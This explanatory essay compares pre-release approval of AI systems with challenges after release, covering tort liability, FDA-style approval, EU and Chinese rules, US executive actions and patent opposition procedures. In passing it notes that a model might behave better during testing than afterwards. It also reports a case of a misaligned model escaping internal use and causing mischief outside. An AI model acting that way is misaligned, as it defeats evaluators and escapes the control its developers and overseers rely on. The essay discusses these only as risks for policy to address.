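# Challenging AI systems after release versus approving them before release

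## Controlling an AI system before release and after it

A government can control a risky product before or after its release. A drug company needs a regulator's clearance before it sells a new medicine. The maker of a new phone app usually needs no clearance, and regulators or courts get involved only if something goes wrong. Lawyers call the first approach ex ante approval, which means that a developer may not release a system until a reviewer has cleared it. Ex post challenge covers any procedure that contests, penalises or withdraws a system after release.

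Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States have mostly released their systems as app makers do, without first getting a regulator's approval. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, describes regulation before release as currently "anemic". That leaves most of the control of AI systems to tort law, the general law under which injured people sue for damages.

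### One product, two paths

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. In tests it very rarely gives a dangerous answer. It may do so more often when the patient takes several drugs at once, but nobody knows how much more often.

If the law requires approval, the company must submit its test results to a reviewer before it can sell the assistant. The reviewer notices that few of the test questions came from patients on five or more drugs, and asks for another trial. The company pays for the trial and loses sales in the meantime, and patients who would have had good advice go without it. The assistant goes on sale only if the new results satisfy the reviewer, so inconclusive results keep it off the market.

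If the law allows release without approval, the assistant goes on sale at once. Some months later, a patient on six drugs follows a bad answer and ends up in hospital. The patient has to find a lawyer, get the record of the conversation, show that the answer and not the illness put them in hospital, and persuade a court that the company should have taken more care. Everyone else keeps using the assistant during this time.

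The assistant is equally dangerous in both stories, but they differ in who has to act and in what happens to the product while its safety is uncertain. Three legal terms describe parts of this difference. Standing is the legal right to bring a particular challenge. The injured patient has standing to sue for damages, but a pharmacist who spotted the flaw and suffered no harm usually does not. The side with the burden of proof must produce the evidence and loses if it falls short. This burden is on the company when it seeks a reviewer's approval and on the patient in court. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. An American civil court ordinarily asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, while a reviewer might want to be 95 per cent sure that a product is safe before millions of people rely on it.

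These settings can decide the outcome by themselves. Suppose the evidence leaves a 40 per cent chance that the assistant is unacceptably dangerous. The product stays in use if a patient must prove danger on the balance of probabilities, but stays off the market if the company must prove safety to 95 per cent, because neither can meet that burden. A legislature can choose these settings separately from the timing of control. For example, it could allow release without approval and still require the company to prove safety as soon as somebody complains.

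### Blocking a safe system, or leaving a dangerous one in use

A reviewer can wrongly block a safe system or leave a dangerous one in use. Given the same evidence, a stricter reviewer leaves fewer dangerous systems in use but blocks more safe ones. More testing can reduce both mistakes, but it takes time, and until it is finished it keeps a safe system off the market, as a refusal would.

Drug regulation leans heavily towards keeping dangerous products out. Larouche and Yu (2025), in *Between Permission and Protection*, call the release of a harmful product a "Type II error" and describe avoiding it as the priority wherever law makes release depend on prior examination. (Other writers number the errors the other way round, depending on which hypothesis they take the reviewer to be testing, so plain descriptions are safer.)

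Releasing a dangerous system is also easier to recognize as a mistake than blocking a safe one. People harmed by a dangerous system are evidence of the danger, but the benefits lost when a safe system never launches are hard to measure. This gives release without prior approval an advantage where harms are small and reversible, because the mistake tends to come to light and someone can then correct it. The advantage disappears if the first serious accident is catastrophic.

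*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that even sophisticated assessment before release cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system in real settings. Drug regulators face a similar problem. Larouche and Yu describe how these regulators keep collecting reports after approval and can respond with public warnings, recalls or complete withdrawal. A regulator with such powers over AI needs a withdrawal threshold, the level to which confidence in a system's safety must fall before the regulator takes it off the market. Economists have modelled the choice of this threshold together with the choice of how much to test before release.

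### Shavell's four factors

The standard economic account of when to rely on lawsuits and when to regulate comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), a working paper that became a journal article in 1984, compared liability, the duty to pay for harm done, with safety rules that apply whether or not harm occurs. Liability can prevent harm as well as compensate for it, because a company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to design its product more safely before anyone sues. Shavell argued that whether this threat is strong enough depends on four factors, which are who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer will be sued, and what each system costs to run. *Restraining ChatGPT* (Sarel 2023) applied all four factors to OpenAI's chatbot.

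If a company understands its product better than any official does, there is a case for letting it choose its own precautions and making it pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1983) makes this case formally in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*. Firms in the model differ in how much harm they could do, and the regulator cannot tell them apart, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

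Sarel thinks AI developers probably know more than regulators, because the technology moves so fast, and counts this in favour of liability. But for the most capable models, much of this knowledge doesn't exist yet. Ramakrishnan notes that the most effective ways of drawing out a model's capabilities, including harmful ones, may become evident only after release. Ramakrishnan also argues that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that few people outside those companies are equipped to study. On this view, the developers' greater knowledge is a reason to have someone independent check their work.

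A company that owes damages cannot lose more than it owns. Sarel finds no general answer to whether AI developers could pay for the harm they cause, since a chatbot that misleads one lawyer does modest damage to one client, while false information spreading through the public could do far more. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people, where damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing ruin may become more reckless, because if it already expects to owe more than it has, another gamble adds little to what it can lose and might earn enough to keep it in business.

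Injurers tend to escape lawsuits when the harm is spread so thinly that no victim finds suing worthwhile, when it takes years to appear, or when nobody can trace it to its source. Many AI harms fit that description. Kaminski (2023), in *The Developing Law of AI*, compares them to environmental damage because they are often widespread, hard to trace, and sometimes still only a risk of future injury when someone wants to sue. Sarel adds that a system may have changed by the time the case begins, so the claimant has to reconstruct how an earlier version behaved.

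American courts have begun to hear the first substantial batch of tort suits over foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. Ramakrishnan cites suicides that chatbots allegedly induced among the harms at issue. The family of someone who died has a strong reason to sue, but a user who lost twenty dollars to a bad answer probably does not, even if a million users lost the same amount.

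Shavell's formal model shows how limited assets and unlikely suits combine. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

*x + p(x)h*.

A developer with assets *y*, who expects a suit with probability *q*, minimises something else:

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*.

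Suppose an accident would cause $10 billion of harm, the developer owns $2 billion, and the chance of a suit is one half. The developer then takes the care appropriate to a harm of $1 billion. In an invented example, spending *x* million dollars on care makes the probability of an accident *p(x)* = 1/(1 + *x*). The right amount to spend is $99 million, which lowers the probability to 1 per cent. The developer actually spends about $31 million, which leaves the probability at a little over 3 per cent. A safety rule avoids this particular problem because the developer must comply regardless of its assets or the chance of a suit.

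**Administrative cost.** Regulation imposes costs on every firm it covers, including harmless ones, while lawsuits arise mainly where somebody has been harmed. Sarel therefore sees cost as a reason to favour liability, and adds that a developer who dislikes one country's rules might move its servers to another. Both points seem weaker for the most advanced models. Only a handful of companies build them, so a rule confined to those models would require few reviews, though a rule covering every product built on them would require many more. Borders also complicate lawsuits. Tran describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely implicated the mayor in a foreign bribery scandal. The claim, which did not go ahead, raised the preliminary question of which country's courts and law applied.

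Sarel concludes that three of the four factors tend to favour liability for ChatGPT, and that the fourth, the possibility of escaping suit, is the difficulty. That seems reasonable for Sarel's running example, in which the chatbot misinforms a lawyer and the lawyer's client is harmed. It is much less convincing for a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, where the developer could not pay for the damage and may not have understood the risk. Ramakrishnan, who has dangers of that size in mind, defends negligence suits but concludes that the law should also require developers to investigate and reduce risks, with independent parties checking them before harm occurs. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees with an earlier article, co-written by Ramakrishnan, that gave tort law a mainly gap-filling role, because Weil thinks liability directly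 addresses the core policy problem of frontier AI. Much of this disagreement depends on how large the worst plausible accident is.

Shavell thought a government could use both regulation and liability. In the companion model, liability alone is enough only if every injurer will face a suit and can pay in full. If suits are very unlikely or assets very small, adding liability to regulation achieves nothing. Over the wide range between these extremes, using both is best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the threat of liability pushes the more dangerous firms above that standard.

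### When an AI system counts as released

The medicines assistant went on sale on a particular day, but many AI systems have no such day. This makes it awkward to apply a rule that covers systems "before release" or a procedure that starts "after" it.

How much control a provider keeps after release depends largely on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on servers that its provider controls, and people use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. The provider can watch for misuse, retrain the model, change its standing instructions or block a customer. This control made it practical to suspend Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It also means that a model can change the week after a reviewer approves it, and someone then has to decide whether the approval still covers the version people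 are using.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and alter a copy. Ramakrishnan explains that somebody with modest technical skill can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards, and that the developer can neither monitor these copies nor correct a flaw it discovers later. An order to withdraw the model might stop new downloads from the developer's own page, but it would not retrieve the copies already on other people's machines. A government that leaves a dangerous system in use can therefore often reverse that mistake for a hosted model but mostly cannot for an open-weight one, which makes the decision to publish far more important. Blocking publication also has drawbacks, because outside researchers need the weights for some kinds of safety work and open models may reduce the power of a few large companies.

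Developers also release models in stages. Ramakrishnan reports that Anthropic gave one powerful recent model only to selected parties, including those responsible for critical infrastructure, before offering it more broadly. Staged release is meant to let defenders find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers get the same tool. A law requiring full approval before any outside use would delay that work, while a law requiring approval only at public launch would leave much real use unreviewed.

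Companies use their strongest models internally, above all for AI research, before any outsider has access. If a deployed system is one in use outside the developer's own testing, then a model that writes the company's software is already deployed, even if no customer has seen it. Ramakrishnan mentions a first known case in which a misaligned model, one pursuing ends its developer did not intend, escaped from internal use at a frontier company and caused mischief outside. A review at commercial launch would have been too late to prevent this.

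Besides suing for damages, there are several ways to contest a system already in use. Post-grant opposition lets outsiders ask the office that approved something to revoke or narrow the approval. A citizen petition is a formal request that an agency take, or refuse to take, a regulatory action. In a qui tam suit, a private person, called the relator, sues on the government's behalf for a share of the money recovered. A recall power lets an authority have a product removed or repaired after it has reached users. For a hosted model, this means cutting off access or changing the model.

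## How pre-release approval works

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test a product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may release it. This is the kind of approval people propose for AI, and it is more demanding than a restaurant licence, which does not require experiments on the food. The regulator needs the test results to judge the product, and firms run the tests it wants because they cannot sell the product otherwise. The usual model is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which controls the sale of new medicines.

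### How a new drug gets approved

The company that wants to sell a drug runs and pays for the tests, which start with animals. Before giving the drug to people, the company must file an application with the FDA, which then has 30 days to object. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and Phase II and III trials look at safety and effectiveness in people who have the disease. The FDA follows these trials on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail.

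The company then combines the trial results with manufacturing data in a very long new drug application. FDA staff check the company's evidence and analysis but do not repeat the trials. The company has the burden of proof, and US law requires "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that the drug works. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to decide within ten months after an initial 60-day check, or within six months if the drug has priority. The trials take years, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the trials, not the agency's decision.

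The FDA can approve the drug or send the company a letter listing what is missing. Approval also settles the label, which tells doctors what the drug is for, how much to give and what to watch for. The agency also inspects factories, collects reports of side effects, and can change the label or take the drug off the market. It often requires more trials after the drug goes on sale, but companies are much less reliable about these than about the trials needed for approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies. Because the drugs were already on sale, the FDA could no longer withhold approval, which was its best means of persuading companies to finish the work.

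Outsiders have a small part in the approval process. The FDA can consult a committee of independent experts, which normally lets members of the public speak at its meetings, but the committee's advice is not binding. A patient group or rival company cannot veto an approval, and much of the application is confidential. Outsiders who think the FDA has misread the evidence mostly have to contest the decision afterwards.

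Approval also changes how companies behave before they apply. The regulator usually demands more evidence than a company would want for its own purposes, so companies test more. They also have a reason to keep the regulator's trust, since the newest drugs tend to earn the most and each one needs its own approval. This second incentive would probably apply to AI developers too, who depend on releasing new models regularly.

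### Where AI fits the drug model badly

The FDA's system relies on conditions that the agency did not create by itself. A drug is the same molecule in the trial and in the pharmacy. Few companies can afford to develop one, and the regulator knows who they are. Reviewers know most of what can go wrong. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and reviewers can draw on decades of research to measure that damage and estimate how often it will occur. Drugs are hard to test or sell in secret, because trials involve hospitals and official registration, and insurers generally pay only for recognised treatments.

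*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) identifies four problems with applying this approach to the most capable AI models: defining the product, uncertainty about harms, the way risks spread, and the difficulty of observing production.

An AI model is harder to define than a drug. The medicines assistant might run on another company's general-purpose model, with extra training on pharmacy data and software that looks up a patient's prescriptions. Either addition can change how dangerous the assistant is, so the law has to specify which changes create a new product that needs a new approval. Such changes also make evidence harder to combine. The FDA can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same drug, but regulators may learn little about a new version of an assistant from accidents with the previous one.

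An unreleased model can do harm if somebody steals it, unlike a drug that fails its trials, which usually goes unused and harms nobody. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether a government should therefore require approval before a large training run, or before a company operates the data centre where it stores the model.

Uncertainty about harms is probably a deeper problem. Drug reviewers can use ordinary statistics. If each patient has probability *p* of a side effect, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if no one in a trial of 3,000 patients has liver failure, a reviewer can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

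Someone could run the same calculation on 3,000 test conversations with the medicines assistant. But if the assistant has a million conversations a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean nearly 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the testers recognise a dangerous answer when they see it. Neither assumption is reliable for a general-purpose model that people use in ways nobody planned.

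The economist Frank Knight used "uncertainty" for cases where people can list the possible events but cannot put probabilities on them. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be worse than this, because nobody has thought of some of the possible events. Developers mainly test for dangerous behaviour by red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, but testers tend to look for failures they can already imagine. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the stress tests of financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Training might also lead a model to behave better during a test than afterwards.

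A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, but an AI system can also harm people who never use it, for example by writing malicious software. A country that refuses to approve such a system gets little protection if the developer releases it somewhere else. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think international agreement on minimum rules would matter far more for AI than it does for medicines.

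Carpenter's remaining worry was that many small laboratories might build powerful models without anyone noticing. So far this seems less serious for the largest models, because training them takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could detect it. It would become more serious if training got much cheaper, or if small groups could make an existing model dangerous by modifying it. Even when the regulator knows about a company, it needs staff to inspect it. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no comparable workforce exists for AI developers.

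Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval might not exist yet, but could develop. Drug regulation also began without a veto over most medicines. A 1906 law let the US government inspect products already on sale and remove them. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, but companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. A government could follow the same path with AI, starting with reporting rules and adding a veto once the tests improve. Carpenter and Ezell recognise that the most severe harms might occur while the government is still learning, and leave conditions that are hard to escape.

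### The argument over licensing

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* that governments have relied too long on control after the fact. Lawsuits take years, companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business, and regulators have far less money than the firms they supervise. Malgieri and Pasquale would make a high-risk system unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. The provider would publish its justification, or at least a summary, and licence fees would help pay for the regulator. Lawsuits and audits would continue alongside the licence.

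Malgieri and Pasquale draw one argument from Italy, where the data protection authority banned ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, in 2023. They think the bans were justified, but many users had come to depend on these systems and were distressed to lose them. By the time the authority acted, it could hurt people either by leaving the systems in use or by removing them. An earlier review might have avoided this choice, though it would not always do so, since drug regulators also sometimes have to withdraw approved medicines that patients rely on. Malgieri and Pasquale also suggest phasing the rules in, perhaps starting with systems that affect more than a million people, but many users would already be attached to a system by the time it reached that size.

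Lyons (2026) argues the opposite in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. Lyons argues that a drug has fixed chemical properties, while a language model meets an almost endless range of requests. Developers with full access to their own models still cannot predict or eliminate hallucinations, false statements that models present as fact. Lyons doubts that a government could do better and thinks its certificate would give "at most a false sense of security".

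But the FDA does not require a drug to have no side effects, and a reviewer could reasonably approve an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines and gets one in 100,000 wrong, if patients would otherwise guess. Lyons's point is stronger where nobody knows which harms to test for, because an official certificate might then make hospitals and insurers less careful without making the model any safer. Malgieri and Pasquale write about specific uses, such as hiring and education, where a reviewer can describe a bad result. Lyons was writing about Anthropic's Mythos, a general model with unusual hacking ability.

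Uncertainty alone does not favour release either, because the outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Lyons therefore needs a separate reason to put that burden on a model's critics, and argues that requiring a licence would suppress innovation and competition.

Lyons also objects that approval protects incumbents. If a review costs $10 million, a company with billions in revenue can easily pay for it, but a start-up with $5 million cannot. Lyons notes that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023, but grants that Altman's concern about safety was probably sincere. A government could reduce this problem by reviewing only models that are very expensive to train, since a firm that can afford the training can afford the review. Such a threshold would not help small firms under Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme, which licenses particular uses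 of AI regardless of what the system cost to build.

Lyons would rely on the developers' own incentives, backed by lawsuits. Anthropic found Mythos's hacking ability in its own tests in 2026 and chose a staged release over a public launch. This is a good example of restraint by one company but weak evidence about what a less cautious competitor would do.

### Self-assessment in Europe and filing in China

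The European Union's AI Act comes closest to what Malgieri and Pasquale want, though they criticised the European Commission's 2021 draft for its limited scope and for letting providers keep their justifications from the public. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for certain uses, including hiring, education, credit and policing. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records, allow for human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy and security. Before the system goes on the market, a conformity assessment checks whether it meets these requirements.

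For most of these uses, the provider does the assessment itself. It compares its own documents and quality system with the Act, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark also found on toys and electrical goods, and enters the system in an EU database. No official has to approve the system first. A biometric system needs assessment by an independent testing organisation, which EU law calls a notified body, unless the provider has followed recognised European standards. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts goes through the assessment that the product's own safety law requires, which often involves a notified body.

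Most of this is therefore not approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, because nobody outside the company has a veto. The company confirms in writing that its own system complies. This still has some value, since an authority that investigates an accident later has a written claim to check. The Act also addresses the problem of changing products by requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset.

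None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models. It requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but not to get permission before release.

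China's filing system works more like a veto. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The company tests the service and the authorities examine the results. By the end of March 2025, the administration had counted 346 services that had completed the process, and it has since added more. A government can evidently review hundreds of AI services. But the rules also require content to reflect "core socialist values", so part of the review is political censorship, and the number of filings doesn't show how well the reviewers would spot a catastrophic risk.

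### Voluntary review in the United States

The United States has no law requiring approval for AI models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after rejecting a stronger draft hours before a planned signing on 21 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, linked the rejection to reported concerns from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser.

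The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners. The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, which may be well before the public launch. The order does not allow the framework to be used as authority for a mandatory licence, and it gives nobody a right to enforce its terms in court.

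*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) pointed out that developers could decline to take part, that the criteria might cover too few models, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. Because the framework focuses on hacking, it would also exclude a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers.

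Events soon cast doubt on whether the process was voluntary. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman said OpenAI had planned an open launch but changed the plan at the government's request. According to Stratfor, the company did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". On 8 July, twelve days after the limited release, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

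The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the suspension implicitly threatened every other developer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also described the result as involuntary preapproval. That description seems fair for GPT-5.6, since OpenAI waited for the government before launching it widely, but that case does not establish that every later model went through the same process.

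This process was far faster than drug approval, but OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no deadline for an answer and no set route of appeal. Under such a system, the government can be lenient with one company and harsh with another without anyone being able to tell. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration that, before an election, counts one party's national committee as a trusted partner but not the other's.

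The framework did not clear this up. CBS News reported that the administration finished it in early August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but had not released it by 10 September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and who had access to it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.

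A separate, voluntary accord covers the companies' internal controls. The White House published it on 29 September, at first without dates. The accord is on "super intelligence", which here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to set up internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

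The auditors have no set deadline. They might find problems that a company has missed or ignored, but the published commitments give them no power to stop a release. In that respect, the accord is closer to financial auditing than to drug approval.

### Turning review into law

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants Congress to go further. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that developers of the most advanced models should have to assess the models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A rule that required approval only at public launch would not cover this internal use. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

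The proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. This is close to Lyons's complaint about incumbents. Amodei's waiting period would slow Anthropic as well as its competitors, so the burden would not fall only on smaller firms. But a rule that slows all the leading companies together could still help them stay ahead, depending on which companies it covers.

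Any American licensing law would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. US courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that require people to get official permission before they speak. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court treated the source code of encryption software as speech and struck down a licence requirement for exporting it. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued a final ruling on the point. Opponents of AI licensing can argue that models are also code, that they produce words and images, and that an official who decides which models the public may use is therefore a censor.

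Supporters reply that programmers write source code partly to explain ideas to one another, whereas a model's weights are billions of numbers that training produces and nobody reads. The First Amendment therefore probably protects weights less than it protects source code, or not at all. Courts also give the government more room to regulate what software does than what it expresses. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but still upheld an order against distributing it because the order was aimed at the program's function. The government could make a similar defence of a licence that depended on whether a model can break into computers, but not of one that depended on the model's political opinions.

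Even a licence that restricts speech can be constitutional if it has the right safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly, to go to court if it wanted to stop a film, and to carry the burden of proof in court. In drug approval, the company carries that burden. The Court has since relaxed some of these requirements for permits that don't depend on the content of speech, which may allow a capability test that puts the burden on the developer. A cautious legislature could put the burden on the government instead, as a draft bill from Anthropic does.

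A licensing requirement is legally weaker if the executive branch creates it without Congress. The Supreme Court expects an agency to have clear authority from Congress before deciding questions of great economic and political importance, and Congress has not passed a law that lets an agency license AI models.

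## Post-grant opposition by outsiders

A reviewer can approve something by mistake because they missed evidence that a competitor, researcher or user has. Post-grant opposition lets these outsiders present that evidence after approval. Most experience with it comes from patents.

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, normally for up to 20 years, and its claims set out what the invention covers. A patent examiner should refuse a claim if the invention is not new or would have been obvious to a specialist. But the proof may be in a trade catalogue or foreign thesis that the examiner never found, and a rival may already know about it.

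### A European case from grant to final decision

In February 2015, the European Patent Office (EPO) granted the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, a patent on a version of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Anyone except the owner may oppose a European patent within nine months of its grant, for a fee of under €1,000. Nine opponents did so. They did not have to show that the patent harmed them, and several were patent attorneys who filed in their own names.

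Opponents can argue that the invention is not patentable, usually because it was already known or obvious. They can also argue that the patent doesn't explain the invention well enough for a specialist to carry it out, or that it goes beyond the original application. They cannot argue simply that the patent is bad for competition. Three examiners decide the case, and the EPO appoints a chair who did not chair the panel that granted the patent.

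In January 2018, the examiners revoked the CRISPR patent. The Broad had relied on an earlier filing date than it was entitled to, and others had published the invention before the correct date. The Broad appealed and lost in January 2020. An appeal suspends a revocation, so the patent stayed in force for almost five years after its grant.

Most oppositions finish sooner. The EPO reports that a standard case took 19.1 months on average in 2025, though "standard" excludes cases with more than one opponent. About 42 per cent of decisions go to appeal, which adds to the delay.

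Opponents of European patents often win. In 2023, the EPO revoked 38 per cent of opposed patents, narrowed about 32 per cent and upheld 30 per cent unchanged, according to Wilson Gunn's *Patent Oppositions at the European Patent Office*. Owners seem to fare even worse on appeal, where Bardehle Pagenberg's *UPC Fact Check* (2025) reports that only 5 per cent of patents survived unchanged in 2024. But the patent firm Mewburn Ellis points out that this figure excludes cases in which the owner had already won and the opponent's appeal failed.

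These figures cannot show how many European patents are bad, because opponents choose which ones to attack. They opposed only 2.1 per cent of granted patents in 2025. The rate was 8.5 per cent in agriculture and food but 0.5 per cent in digital technology, the field closest to AI. One possible reason is that large technology companies hold so many patents that each can retaliate against the others. AI developers might be similarly reluctant to oppose each other's approvals.

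The option to narrow an approval would be useful for AI. If an opponent showed that the medicines assistant was unreliable for patients taking five or more drugs, the tribunal could limit the assistant's approval to patients taking fewer.

### The two American procedures

The America Invents Act of 2011 created two ways to challenge a patent at the United States Patent and Trademark Office. Post-grant review resembles European opposition. Inter partes review becomes available later and allows fewer arguments, but challengers use it far more.

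| | European opposition | US post-grant review | US inter partes review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Anyone except the owner | Anyone except the owner or a federal agency | Anyone except the owner or a federal agency |
| When | Within nine months of grant | Within nine months of grant | After the post-grant review period; within one year for a company sued over the patent |
| Grounds | Not patentable, badly explained, or broader than the original application | Almost any ground of invalidity | Not new or obvious, using only patents and printed publications |
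| Threshold for a hearing | A valid notice and fee | More likely than not that one claim is invalid, or an important unsettled legal question | Reasonable likelihood of defeating one claim |
| Usual length | 19.1 months for a standard case | About 18 months from filing | About 18 months from filing |
| Using the same arguments later in court | Allowed | Barred after a final decision | Barred after a final decision |

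An American challenger must first persuade the USPTO to open a trial, a step called institution that usually takes about six months. The Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a body of administrative judges inside the USPTO, then has a year to decide, or 18 months if it has good reason. The official fees for an inter partes review came to about $52,000 in 2025, not including lawyers' fees.

The board applies a lower standard of proof than a court. According to the law firm Finnegan, a challenger at the board must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not), while a challenger in court needs "clear and convincing" evidence. A challenger with a 60 per cent chance of being right should therefore win at the board and lose in court. In return, a challenger that gets a final decision from the board may not argue in court anything it raised, or reasonably could have raised,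 at the board.

Public-interest groups may also be unable to appeal if their challenge fails. Consumer Watchdog, a non-profit, challenged a stem-cell patent under an older procedure. In 2014, a federal appeals court dismissed its appeal because the group had suffered no injury of its own. An AI safety group could face the same obstacle, even if Congress let it oppose an approval before an agency.

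### How the United States restricted challenges

The new procedures made it much easier to get rid of bad patents. Merges, a patent scholar, wrote in 2023 that invalidations had risen by more than 400 per cent since the 2011 Act. In recent years, roughly two thirds of the board's final decisions have found every challenged claim invalid, though these cases had already passed the first screening.

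The USPTO began to restrict access to post-grant trials in 2025. It had long been able to refuse a trial for reasons other than the strength of the challenge, such as a lawsuit already under way. In February, Acting Director Coke Morgan Stewart withdrew guidance that had limited these refusals. From March, the director decided whether to refuse a trial on such grounds, and could now do so for an older patent because its owner had "settled expectations". RPX's *PTAB Institution Rates Dropped in 2025 Amid Discretionary Denial Expansion* reports that the share of petitions that led to a trial fell from 68 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 23 per cent in the third.

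In October 2025, the next director, John Squires, took over the remaining institution decisions and proposed a stricter rule, described in Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Proposes New Institution Rules and Director Takes Over Merits-Based Institution Decisions* (2025). Under the proposal, the board could not review claims that had already survived a challenge elsewhere, according to Fish & Richardson's *USPTO's Proposed IPR Institution Rule Advances to Final Review*. It also could not review claims if a court was likely to decide first. Finnegan adds that a petitioner would probably have to give up arguing in any other forum that the invention was old or obvious.

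There is a reasonable case for some limits, since an owner may have to defend the same patent repeatedly. According to The National Law Review's *USPTO's PTAB Rulemaking Signals a Major Shift in IPR Practice* (2026), the USPTO wants to focus on patents that have not already been challenged extensively in court. But the proposed bar would apply even if the earlier challenger was a different company with weaker evidence. The final rule went to the White House for review in July 2026 and was still there in mid-October.

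Challengers filed petitions at a nearly two thirds lower annual rate after September 2025. They filed 1,433 in the year to that month, according to Rothwell Figg's *Trial Statistics Trends at the PTAB*, and 395 in the following nine months, according to the USPTO's *PTAB Trial Statistics* (2026). Of those 395, 355 were for inter partes review.

The share of inter partes petitions leading to a trial recovered to 57 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Unified Patents, a company that files patent challenges and opposes the restrictions. But the figure covers only 96 decisions, and companies may now be filing only their strongest cases.

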